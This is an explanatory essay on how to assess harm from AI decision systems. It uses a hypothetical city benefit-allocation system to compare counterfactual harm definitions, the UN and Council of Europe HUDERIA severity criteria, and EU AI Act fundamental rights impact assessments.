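In some settings, giving extra weight to harm can reduce it with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced the expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

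Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harm, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than the default level.
- The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

They add a test for "strict" harm. An action is not strictly harmful if the alternative would in fact have led to something even worse. The manufacturer of Bob's car can therefore admit harm and still claim a justification.

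*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the better alternative, whichever gap is smaller. Harm therefore cannot exceed what an alternative could have prevented. If the default is full payment, refusing a valid claim for 2,000 causes 2,000 of harm, because approving it would have avoided that loss. A diner who has only $5 and leaves all of it as a tip does the waiter no harm, even if the normal tip is $20.

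The same paper recalculates the harm from the two treatments, with recovery as the default and each treatment as an alternative to the other. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 now harms 16%, because a fifth of its patients die and Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of those if the effects of the two treatments are independent. Treatment 1 does less harm under both definitions, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4.

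Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is "no treatment", a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Similarly, if the city's default were to pay no one, it could close the benefit office without harming any tenant. Richens and colleagues can answer that the default should fit the question. In one of their examples, the default is the standard treatment, so a doctor's failure to give it counts as harm.

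The definition by Beckers and colleagues has counterexamples too. In one, a thief takes money from Bob, and a sympathetic colleague then gives Bob the same amount. If the default is Bob's original wealth, the theft isn't a harm under this definition, because he ends up where he started. The same problem arises with the 1,960 claimants who eventually received full payment. An assessor who looked only at their bank balances at the end of the process would find no harm. Counting the months without rent money as part of the outcome would avoid this.

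Neither definition includes a rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues say that they have no general recipe and that reasonable people can disagree, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner. This is a limitation, but if assessors write down the default they used, others can at least challenge it.

### Counting people who would have done better

The figure of 1,500 in the housing case depends on knowing what the clerks would have done with each file, which a real city probably wouldn't know. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows why totals can't replace this knowledge. If a website's click rate is 50% both before and after a change, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every clicker stop clicking and everyone else start. Even exact totals give only a range for the number of people who lost out.

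In the city, clerks make 3,000 wrong refusals and the system makes 2,000, so the number of newly refused people could be anywhere from 0 to 2,000. It is 0 if the clerks would have refused everyone the system wrongly refuses, and 2,000 if the two groups don't overlap.

Kallus narrows such ranges by dividing people according to known characteristics. Suppose the city's totals break down like this:

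| Claimants with a right to benefit | Wrong refusals by clerks | Wrong refusals by the system | Possible number newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pay | 2,500 | 200 | 0 to 200 |
| Irregular pay | 500 | 1,800 | 1,300 to 1,800 |
| All | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,300 to 2,000 |

The city can now rule out "no harm" on the person-by-person baseline, even though the overall total fell by 1,000. It could get closer to the true figure by having clerks decide a sample of the refused files without seeing the system's answers. Two clerks might disagree about the same file, so the result would still be an estimate.

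Some researchers build this kind of comparison into the system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers software that supports a human expert and counts harm only where the expert would have been right alone. The user sets a limit, and the method looks for settings that keep average harm below it. By the same standard, the city's system harms 1.5% of claimants, so it would pass a limit of 2% and fail one of 1%. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the share of people an action harms from the size of their losses. The city would need both measures, since 1,500 delays of a year do far more harm than 1,500 delays of a week.

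Person-by-person comparison has a further problem when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs an example with tuberculosis treatments and ranks six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Option | Outcomes, with their rank |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
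| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms could therefore end up with one that leaves most patients worse off than no treatment would. A city that compares each software update only with the previous version runs the same risk.

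The circle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison and because counting people ignores how much each gains or loses. The formula by Richens and colleagues avoids the circle if the assessor keeps one default throughout, since every option then gets a single score. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop the person-by-person question and compare average utilities, which they call the "interventionist" approach. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options average 3.5.

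The averages have the advantage that an experiment can measure them. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the two approaches lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The decisions differ when a decision-maker gives extra weight to harm. According to *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), when the outcome is death, a counterfactual policy will then generally result in more deaths than an interventionist one. Likewise, the council with λ = 1 accepts 1,000 more wrong refusals a year by keeping the clerks.

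That argument for averages is strong when the people affected are interchangeable to the council. It is weaker here because most of the newly refused have irregular pay, while most of those spared have regular pay, and the people with irregular pay never agreed to the exchange.

### Harm to groups and to society

Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, while the other harms only members of an identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. Most people would judge the two policies differently, even though the individual harms add up to the same total. Beckers and colleagues propose a penalty that applies when a group's average harm exceeds the population's by a set margin. However, the assessor has to list the groups in advance and might leave out workers with irregular pay.

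Smuha calls harm to a group "collective" and treats it as the sum of what its members suffer. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares, including people who never deal with the system. In one of Smuha's examples, a biased facial recognition system harms the person it discriminates against and, collectively, the people of colour subjected to it. It also damages every resident's interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

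Another of Smuha's examples is close to the city's case. When public bodies use AI to allocate welfare benefits, the system's design and data shape how the legal rules apply, often in ways that nobody can see. Officials may be unable to judge whether the decisions they sign are justified. This weakens their accountability, and with it the rule of law. If no official in the city can explain why the system refused a claim, accountability has declined, even if every refusal is correct. The table of wrong refusals would not show that decline.

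Individual baselines miss this kind of harm. They compare outcomes only for the people whose claims the city decides, so a resident who never applies has no outcome to compare. The damage also often appears years later and builds up over many uses. If 50 cities adopt the same opaque software, removing it from any one of them may make no visible difference to public trust, and a comparison with and without that city's system would find no harm. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, describes the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems as a blind spot in EU rules, which concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm.

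Smuha argues that legal remedies based on individual harm have the same weakness. People may not know that a system has harmed them, or may find the loss too small to justify a lawsuit. They may also have consented in return for some personal advantage. A tenant whose money arrives two weeks late has little reason to go to court, even if the same fault affects thousands of others.

Adding up a small loss for each resident is an unreliable way to measure harm to society, because nobody knows how large the loss is, and a small error in the estimate becomes huge when multiplied by a million residents. The method might still work in principle, since a sceptic could argue that society's interests are just the interests of its members. Smuha accepts that abstract interests are hard to measure and suggests breaking them into parts, as the World Justice Project does in its index of the rule of law.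 Smuha's model is environmental law, which requires impact assessments with public participation and lets people challenge decisions without proving that they personally suffered harm.

For the benefit system, the parts might include the share of refusals that an official can explain and the share of appeals that the city decides on time. These figures need a baseline too. If the city never recorded how often its clerks could explain a refusal before the system was introduced, it will have no earlier figure to compare with the current one.

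## How severity is broken into scale, scope and reversibility

After choosing a baseline and finding that some people are worse off, an assessor must judge how bad the harm is. Many assessment tools divide this judgement into three parts. Scale is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it, scope is how many people suffer it, and reversibility is how far those people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. The division comes from a United Nations text about companies and human rights, and the AI assessment tools that adopted it have changed what each part covers.

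### Severity in the UN Guiding Principles

The commentary on Principle 14 of the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* bases the severity of an impact on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". John Ruggie developed the principles as a special representative of the Secretary-General, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They are not binding law, but they set out the UN's expectation that every company avoid infringing human rights and deal with any harm it is involved in. Under the principles, a company that cannot deal with everything at once, as may happen if it has hundreds of suppliers, should start with the most severe impacts.

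*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN human rights office's guide to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, defines scale as the gravity of an impact and scope as the number of people it affects now or will affect later, for instance through slow environmental damage. Irremediability means any limit on how fully a remedy can restore the position people were in beforehand, or an equivalent one. Financial compensation matters only to the extent that it can achieve that restoration.

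An impact needs only one of these characteristics to be severe, though they often occur together. The loss of 40 homes in the city's case is therefore severe, even though it affects only 0.04% of claimants.

Severity in this sense is relative. Under the United Nations commentary on Principle 24, a company compares each impact with the others it has identified, so the impact ranked first at one company might rank near the bottom at another. The ranking helps a company decide which impacts to address first, but it doesn't provide a measure for comparing companies or setting a legal threshold.

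The United Nations guide gives probability a smaller role than most risk management does. It treats severity as the dominant factor and rejects low probability alone as a reason to give a severe impact less priority. Delay matters more than probability because it can make harm harder to remedy. If a company unfairly dismisses workers and is slow to put things right, the workers may have moved away to look for other jobs, which makes them harder to reinstate. Principle 24 therefore gives priority to the most severe impacts and to those that would become irremediable if the company waited.

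These rules for companies would cover the firm that sold the city its software. The city is a public authority, so it has the state's legal duties under human rights treaties.

### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, adapted these criteria for AI. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains voluntary guidance, for public bodies and companies, on assessing what AI systems could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and a set of supporting resources in February 2026. HUDERIA has four elements:

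- **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** The team collects information about the system and its surroundings, identifies possible impacts and decides how much further assessment the system needs.
- **Stakeholder engagement.** The team seeks the views of people whom the system may affect, especially those with little influence over its design.
- **Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each impact could come about and rates it.
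- **Mitigation plan.** The team decides how to prevent or reduce the impacts and, where appropriate, how people can obtain a remedy.

A team may reorder the elements or use only some of them, and it should repeat the assessment as the system and its surroundings change.

COBRA has four steps. In the city, the team would first describe the system's purpose, its data and the people who depend on it. It would then look for risk factors, conditions associated with a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. These can come from the field of use (public benefits), the design (such as training data with few irregular pay slips) or the conditions of use (too few staff to handle appeals). Next, the team would list the possible impacts and give each a provisional rating on four variables, before moving to triage, the last step.

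| Variable | Meaning in HUDERIA | In the city's case |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the expected consequence is | Losing a home is worse than receiving money late |
| Scope | How many people the impact affects, and over what time | 2,000 wrong refusals a year, with effects lasting from weeks to years |
| Reversibility | How far people can return to their situation before the impact, or an equivalent one | Back payment restores many tenants' finances but doesn't return a home |
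| Probability | How likely the impact is | 1 in 50 claims for a wrong refusal, 1 in 2,500 for a lost home |

Like the United Nations, the Council of Europe breaks severity into scale, scope and reversibility, but it defines scope more broadly to include time and, in the COBRA part, the vulnerability of the people affected. The Council says assessors should also consider a group's "level of exposure", the proportion of its members whom the system harms. Its example is people with low incomes who face a model that allocates public benefits.

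This measure would show a disparity between groups that the city's totals don't show. In the breakdown used earlier, 1,800 of the 2,000 wrongly refused claimants had irregular pay. If 9,000 of the 100,000 claimants have irregular pay, the system wrongly refuses 20% of them, compared with about 0.2% of other claimants.

The resources for rating scope are loose. COBRA illustrates the number of people affected with four systems:

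- small: a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, run by an organisation with 60 employees
- moderate: a filter for about 10,000 job applicants a year
- large: a health insurer's prediction system covering 1.2 million people
- very large: an identity platform covering more than 50 million people

The Council of Europe sets no boundaries between these sizes, so the city's 100,000 claimants could count as a moderate or large group. The figure in the smallest example is the number of staff at the organisation, although the survivors are the people at risk.

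COBRA's question about time concerns the longest period over which a system could affect people, but its example of a short-term effect fits the length of a conversation better. The example is a municipal housing chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices. A wrong answer about the deadline for contesting an eviction takes seconds to give but could cause a tenant to lose their home.

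### Triage and the "zero questions"

Triage avoids burdening teams whose systems are harmless. A team can stop after COBRA if it finds that its system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or would affect them only insignificantly. It can also abandon a system that is incompatible with human rights. If serious impacts are possible, it takes whatever further steps seem proportionate.

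The option to stop an assessment because an impact is unlikely fits poorly with the United Nations guide, under which a low probability does not excuse neglecting a severe impact. A hurried team in the city could stop after finding that the probability of losing a home is 1 in 2,500, although HUDERIA would also let it count the homes lost per year.

To help a team decide whether to build or use a system at all, the Council of Europe provides six "zero questions". In shortened form, they are:

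- Is AI appropriate for this problem, or would existing tools and procedures do better?
- How far will the system meet the needs of the organisation that uses it?
- How fairly will its impacts fall on different groups?
- Are the data good enough, and do they represent the people concerned?
- Does the organisation have the staff and money to reduce the risks?
- Could people misuse the system, or use it beyond its intended purpose?

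For the question about existing procedures, the team should consider the "marginal risk" that AI adds. This means comparing the AI with the clerks, and the city could point to the fall in total errors. The city would do badly on the fairness question because of the claimants with irregular pay. The Council sets no pass mark and doesn't say which answer should prevail.

HUDERIA's zero questions are used to weigh a system's benefits against its risks. The United Nations is stricter with companies. Under its commentary on Principle 11, a company's work to support human rights does not offset a failure to respect them. Shorter queues for other tenants could therefore help to justify the system under HUDERIA, but the software firm could not use them to excuse the wrong refusals under the UN principles.

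### Ratings without a combining rule

A team that has rated all four variables still has no overall level of risk. The Council of Europe suggests that teams consider adopting a method for combining the ratings, such as a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules. It leaves the choice to authorities and project teams because HUDERIA has to work under different national laws, in different industries and for organisations with different needs and capacities. Another reason is that the Council wants people to be able to use HUDERIA alongside other frameworks, including those of ISO, NIST and the EU.

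It does advise that, for human rights, a team may take into account grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, the team may consider widespread and long-lasting effects. In the city, a team following the human rights advice would record the 40 evictions and the 1,960 late payments separately.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wrote the original proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), which used a formula to calculate a risk index. The formula added up to 4 points for likelihood to a combined maximum of 6 points for gravity and the number of people affected. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the way this index was built, including its use of absolute numbers of people, which ignore context. For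 example, 500 people are a larger share of the population in a village than in a capital city.

The index also left out remediability, which the 2022 proposal graded separately by the effort needed to overcome the harm. Two harms of equal gravity, reach and likelihood would have received the same score even if one lasted a week and the other could never be put right.

Leaving out the formula avoids these faults, and may be more honest as long as nobody can show that one formula is better than another. But HUDERIA then gives only a profile of a system's possible harms, so anyone who wants a single measure has to add their own formula. Two cities could therefore give their systems identical ratings and still assign them different levels of risk.

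### The criteria in Article 7(2) of the AI Act

When the European Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's high-risk list, it must compare the use's risk with that of uses already listed, taking into account the eleven criteria in Article 7(2). These criteria address most of the same factors as HUDERIA but arrange them differently.

| Subject | Criteria in Article 7(2) |
|---|---|
| Scale and scope | How intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group (f); how widely people use the system (b) |
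| Reversibility | Whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse, given the technical solutions available (i) |
| Remedies and prevention | Whether EU law provides effective redress, not counting claims for damages, and effective measures to prevent or minimise the risk (k) |
| Vulnerability | Whether people depend on the outcome and cannot reasonably opt out (g); whether they are in a weak position towards the deployer (h) |
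| Evidence of harm | Harm already done, or significant concerns about its likelihood (e) |
| The system and its benefits | Intended purpose (a); data (c); autonomy and the possibility of human override (d); size and likelihood of benefits (j) |

The Act puts scale and scope into a single criterion and gives no weights. The eleven criteria also have a narrower purpose than HUDERIA's variables. The Commission uses them to judge types of use. The city would not apply them to its own system, whose use is already on the list.

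Criterion (i) considers how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, but it includes a clause under which an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily corrigible or reversible. The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk of one of these impacts, so the criterion does little to distinguish one candidate from another. The clause does stop a provider from arguing that a system is harmless because users can appeal.

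The clause gives a different result from the UN definition in mild cases. Suppose the city wrongly refuses a claim on Monday and corrects the error on Tuesday, before any rent is due. The tenant is fully restored under the UN definition, but Article 7(2) still treats the refusal as not easily reversible if it had an adverse impact on a fundamental right.

### Four meanings of reversibility

An official who calls the city's refusals reversible could mean that the city can undo them, that tenants can recover what they lost, that recovery takes little effort, or that the law provides a remedy. Which of these are true depends on whether a tenant is paid late or loses their home.

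| Meaning | 1,960 tenants paid late | 40 tenants who lose their homes |
|---|---|---|
| The city can undo the decision | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant can return to the earlier situation or an equivalent one | Largely, if the delay leaves no lasting debt | Not through back payment |
| The effort that recovery takes | From one letter to months of appeals and borrowing | A search for a new home, a deposit, perhaps a new school |
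| A legal remedy exists | An appeal | An appeal, and perhaps a claim for damages |

If reversible means that the decision can be undone, all 2,000 wrong refusals are reversible, because a clerk can change "refused" to "approved" in every file. Changing the files does not undo the 40 evictions. A landlord may have let the flat to another family, and paying the arrears gives the former tenant no right to move back in.

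Official texts use "reversibility" in different senses. Criterion (i) of the AI Act concerns the outcome and the technical means of correcting it, which suggests undoing the decision, although its clause on fundamental rights also concerns the person affected. The United Nations and the Council of Europe define reversibility by the person's situation. The Council of Europe advises assessors to establish it by considering the effort needed to overcome the harm, which can vary with a person's age and social position. Some matrices for rating effects on rights also score the "effort of remediation".

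Measuring reversibility by the effort recovery takes can give the opposite result from measuring it by how fully the person recovers. A tenant might recover completely, but only after two years of letters, hearings and loans. Another might spend no effort because nothing useful can be done.

The meaning of remediability can shift even within one paper. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025), which develops a method for testing language models and applies it to political news, introduces remediability as the feasibility of redress. It later describes the term as the ability to mitigate a harm after it has occurred, and finally as whether human review can mitigate the harm downstream, as when an editor corrects a factual error. An editor who catches a false story before publication prevents the harm, whereas a correction printed a week later offers redress after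 some readers have already repeated the story. Giving both cases the same remediability rating confuses a lower probability of harm with better recovery from it.

A legal remedy is the weakest evidence that people will recover. According to the United Nations principles, a claim can cost too much, claimants may be unable to find a lawyer, and the courts may offer no good way to combine many small claims. People at a disadvantage often face further barriers. A United Nations working group later examined remedies from the claimants' side and argued that people should be able to seek several kinds of remedy without fear of victimisation. In the city, a tenant who doesn't understand the refusal letter can make little use of a right of appeal.

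### Time and savings

Whether the city can restore a tenant depends on how quickly it acts and on how long the tenant can wait. A rough estimate of the time available is

T = S/b + L

where S is the tenant's savings, b is the monthly benefit and L is the time between the first missed rent payment and the loss of the home. The estimate assumes that the tenant spends the savings only on the missing part of the rent.

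Suppose a city wrongly refuses two tenants the 600 a month it owes each of them, and an eviction takes five months from the first missed rent payment. A tenant with savings of 2,400 can cover the shortfall for four months, so would be evicted after nine. A tenant without savings would be evicted after five. If the city corrects both errors after six months, it pays each tenant 3,600. The first can replace the spent savings and still has a home, but the second has already lost theirs.

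A single rating for "wrong refusal of a benefit" hides this difference. To rate reversibility properly, the city must know how long its corrections take and how many of the refused tenants could wait that long. The city could also make more of the harm reversible by changing the order in which it hears appeals. Under Principle 24, the appeals office should first take cases where delay would do permanent damage, so a tenant with an eviction hearing next week would go ahead of one with larger arrears and a patient landlord. Fewer than 40 people might then lose their homes, even with the same software and error rate.

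Raman and colleagues leave remediability out of their measurements of models for a related reason. Remediability depends on the organisation using the model. Their reasoning also applies to the city's supplier, which can estimate how often its software wrongly refuses a claim but cannot rate the reversibility of the damage without knowing how the city handles appeals.

### What counts as an equivalent situation

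The UN and HUDERIA definitions both include restoration to an equivalent of the earlier situation, but neither specifies who should judge equivalence. That judgment can be difficult even for withheld benefits, where the city owes a sum of money. A tenant who borrowed to cover the rent has also paid interest, so paying the benefit in full still leaves the tenant with a loss.

Equivalence is much harder to judge for a home. The city might find an evicted family another flat of the same size at the same rent, which an official could call equivalent. But the children may have to change schools, and a disabled parent may lose the neighbour who helped with shopping. The assessor could leave the judgement to the family, but people with nowhere to sleep may accept almost any offer, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the flat makes up for what they lost.

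In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe ranks responses to harm in the order avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate, and reserves compensation for cases where the other three are neither possible nor effective. This ranking separates restoring people from compensating them, but the definition of reversibility blurs the distinction by counting an equivalent as restoration. The AI Act excludes claims for damages from the redress that counts under criterion (k), which suggests similar doubts about monetary compensation.

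According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the European Commission concluded while preparing the Act that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. The paper points to proposals to rank severity on an ordinal scale instead, but a ranking wouldn't show how large a payment could make up for an eviction.

Both definitions also use the earlier situation as their baseline. Read literally, they would make the refusal of a new claimant fully reversible, because a tenant who never receives any money is already in that situation. The United Nations guide offers a way to avoid this result by defining an adverse impact as one that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their rights. The tenant had a valid claim to the money before the refusal, so restoration means honouring that claim. An assessor who uses the three headings without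 this definition should state the entitlement explicitly.

### Counting the same fact twice

Dividing severity into parts helps only if each part adds something, and the parts can easily overlap, as duration shows. HUDERIA includes duration in scope, together with the number of people affected. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for assessing how large online platforms affect fundamental rights, in which duration is rated separately from scope and reversibility. Canada's questionnaire also has separate questions on duration and reversibility.

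Including duration in scope can change a comparison substantially. The city's late payments affect 49 times as many people as the evictions. But if a late payment lasts three months on average and an eviction affects a tenant for ten years, the late payments amount to 5,880 person-months and the evictions to 4,800. The two harms then have similar scope, though this measure doesn't account for which is worse to live through.

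Rating duration separately creates a different problem, because it overlaps with reversibility at the top of the scales. In most cases the two are distinct. A refusal that the city corrects after two years does long-lasting but reversible damage, while the leak of a medical record is irreversible even if the embarrassment fades within weeks. But the duration scale of Sekwenz and colleagues ends at "permanent" and their reversibility scale at "irreversible", so a home lost for good would receive the highest rating on both.

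Suppose an assessor rates each criterion from 1 to 4 and adds the ratings, with higher numbers for harms that are harder to reverse:

| Harm | Scale | Number of people | Irreversibility | Total | Duration | Total with duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Evictions | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The evictions' lead grows from 3 points to 5, even though the irreversibility rating already accounted for the loss being permanent. A city may well want to give permanent harm this much weight, but it should say openly that it is doing so.

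In the toolkit by Sekwenz and colleagues, assessors rate reversibility three times, for the interference with a right, the effect on people's wellbeing and their financial loss. There is good reason to rate these separately, since back payment can repair a tenant's finances without relieving their anxiety. The ratings are informative as long as they stay separate, because adding them up would count reversibility three times.

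Vulnerability is harder to assign to a single component of severity. In HUDERIA, it affects scale because some people suffer the same harm more acutely, scope because some groups are more exposed, and reversibility because some people are less able to recover. Three of the criteria in Article 7(2) concern vulnerability: disproportionate effects on a group, dependence on the outcome, and a weak position towards the deployer. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) treats it both as a risk factor in its own right and as something that increases severity. Raman and colleagues use misinformation about a vulnerable group as an example under both scale and scope, since it can increase both.

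Some of this repetition is legitimate. A cleaner with irregular shifts and no savings is more likely to receive a wrong refusal, suffers more from each missed payment and has less time before an eviction. An assessor who recorded only one of these three separate facts would underestimate the harm. But writing "low income" under every heading and raising each rating for that reason alone would exaggerate it. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* warns against such unjustified overweighting. Assessors can avoid this by noting beside each rating whether the vulnerability changes the size of the loss, the number of people who suffer it or their chance of recovery.

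An appeals office can distort the result in the other direction. If the city rates wrong refusals as easily reversible because tenants can appeal, and then lists the appeals office in its mitigation plan as a reason to lower the risk again, it counts the office twice. It could avoid this by rating every harm first as if the office did not exist and then again with the office working at its actual speed. The difference between the two ratings would show how much the office helps, and a long queue of appeals would make that difference smaller.

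## Measuring effects on fundamental rights

A tenant who misses two months of housing benefit can calculate exactly how much money is missing, but it is much harder to measure how much of a right the tenant has lost. Some lawyers doubt that people can lose a right by degrees at all. This matters in practice because the EU AI Act will require many organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect fundamental rights. In the EU, these are mainly the 50 rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, including human dignity, data protection, non-discrimination, and social and housing assistance.

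### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The city is a public body, so its assessment would have to cover:

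- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people this use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the city will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints

The city would report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when the facts change. The FRIA complements the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, by the law professor Alessandro Mantelero, the European Parliament secured the duty to conduct a FRIA in response to a Commission proposal that had not built rights properly into its risk model. Mantelero calls the design of methods for such assessments the "elephant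 in the room" of the Act.

Article 27 sets no scale for severity or likelihood, which enter only through the Act's definition of risk. A city that listed "wrong refusals" without estimating either would arguably not have described a risk as the Act defines it, but the Act doesn't explain how to make those estimates.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, presents the draft template, a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1). The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office also plans to have some deployers test the draft on their own systems.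 Deployers will have to use the final template, and the duty to carry out an assessment applies from 2 December 2027.

A common form will make assessments easier to compare, but if it lets deployers choose how to rate severity and likelihood, two cities could complete it using different methods. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that organisations may treat the whole exercise as a checklist.

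### Whether a right can be affected by degrees

The rights-based view holds that an organisation either respects a right or violates it. This creates a difficulty for risk assessment, which Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit raised in their 2015 article *A risk to a right?*. They argued, in Malgieri and Santos's summary, that merging risks with rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways.

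In the city's case, a risk manager who reads that 2% of claims are wrongly refused may decide that 2% is tolerable. But a tenant with a right to the money can demand it whatever the percentage. If the city starts to describe violations of that right as a 2% risk, it may come to treat the right as something it only has to honour most of the time.

Mireille Hildebrandt and Katerina Demetzou, two other lawyers whom Malgieri and Santos discuss, defend the yes-or-no view by noting that the EU's Court of Justice looks for violations and does not require proof of harm. If the city unlawfully kept copies of tenants' bank statements, it would violate their right to data protection even if nobody ever opened the files.

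An assessor who measures only harm would probably rate that violation very low. Malgieri and Santos accept that the harm-based approach is more predictable, because an assessor can work from a list of known types of damage and estimate how often each occurs. They object that it works best for money and health, where measures already exist, so it tends to neglect privacy, freedom of expression and rights that communities hold together. The yes-or-no view avoids this bias but gives an assessor no way to decide which of ten possible violations to deal with first.

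Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave speak of risk while keeping the view that a right is either violated or not. On Malgieri and Santos's reading, they treat a risk to a right as uncertainty about the law. With a new technology, nobody can be sure whether a court would find a violation, so an organisation should be cautious when its conduct comes close to a clear violation.

This probability differs from the one in the Act's definition of risk. Suppose the city knows that a software update will delay 10,000 payments by one day. The only doubt is whether a court would call the delay a violation. If a tenant faces eviction after a wrong refusal, the legal position may be clear but the eviction uncertain. An assessor who enters both cases under "likelihood" has recorded two unrelated probabilities in one column. Malgieri and Santos add that closeness to a clear violation is a vague guide, since somebody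 has to decide which violations are clear. It is also a poor guide to severity, because a trivial breach can be legally certain.

Malgieri and Santos propose grading interferences with fundamental rights instead of violations of them. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life, filming them there interferes more, filming them in their living room still more, and filming them in the toilet most of all. A court would find a violation at some point on this spectrum, but the interferences below that point still differ in severity.

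They find support in EU case law. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court of Justice held that a law on storing traffic and location data interfered so seriously with rights that only the fight against serious crime could justify it. In its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court wrote of "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

These judgments show that interferences with rights can be more or less serious, but they offer less support for giving them numerical scores. The court grades an interference to decide how good a reason the state needs for it, and distinguishing serious from less serious interferences is mostly enough for that. It does not need to decide whether an interference with privacy is 20% worse than an interference with free expression.

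### Malgieri and Santos's parameters

The proposal consists of 13 parameters in three groups. An assessor rates each one low, medium or high.

| Group | Parameter | What the assessor considers |
|---|---|---|
| The breach of law | Instructions in the law | Whether the law treats the breach as serious, imposes a special duty of care or sets a higher fine |
| | Reversibility | Whether the organisation can reverse the breach itself |
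| | Duration | How long the breach lasts and how often it recurs |
| | Scope | How many people and cases it could involve, and over what area |
| | Multiple breaches | Whether the same conduct breaks other rules |
| Perceived severity | Society | Expert opinion, studies and statistics |
| | Groups | The views of affected groups, especially marginalised ones |
| | Individuals | The views of affected people or of others like them |
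| Consequences for people | Economic loss | Lost income, the cost of a remedy, missed opportunities |
| | Time | Time lost, time spent on a remedy, duration of the effects |
| | Scale | The number of people affected, directly or indirectly |
| | Reversibility | How far people can return to their earlier situation |
| | Well-being | Health, mental integrity, life opportunities, social standing |

The table does not include intention. Yeung and Bygrave had suggested culpability as a sign of severity, but Malgieri and Santos think it matters for the punishment, not the size of the interference. A tenant who receives no rent money is in the same position whether the city was careless or malicious.

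The parameters capture features of the city's case that a single "severity" rating would hide. The city is a public authority dealing with people who depend on it, which suggests a duty of care and so a high rating under the first parameter. The time that tenants spend on appeals is assessed separately. The scale parameter includes people whom a breach affects indirectly, such as neighbours who hear about the refusals and decide not to apply.

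Malgieri and Santos want to replace words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which they regard as uninformative synonyms for severity. Several of their own parameters avoid this problem. An assessor can find out how many people missed a payment, for how many months, and how much interest they paid without first judging how severe the refusals were.

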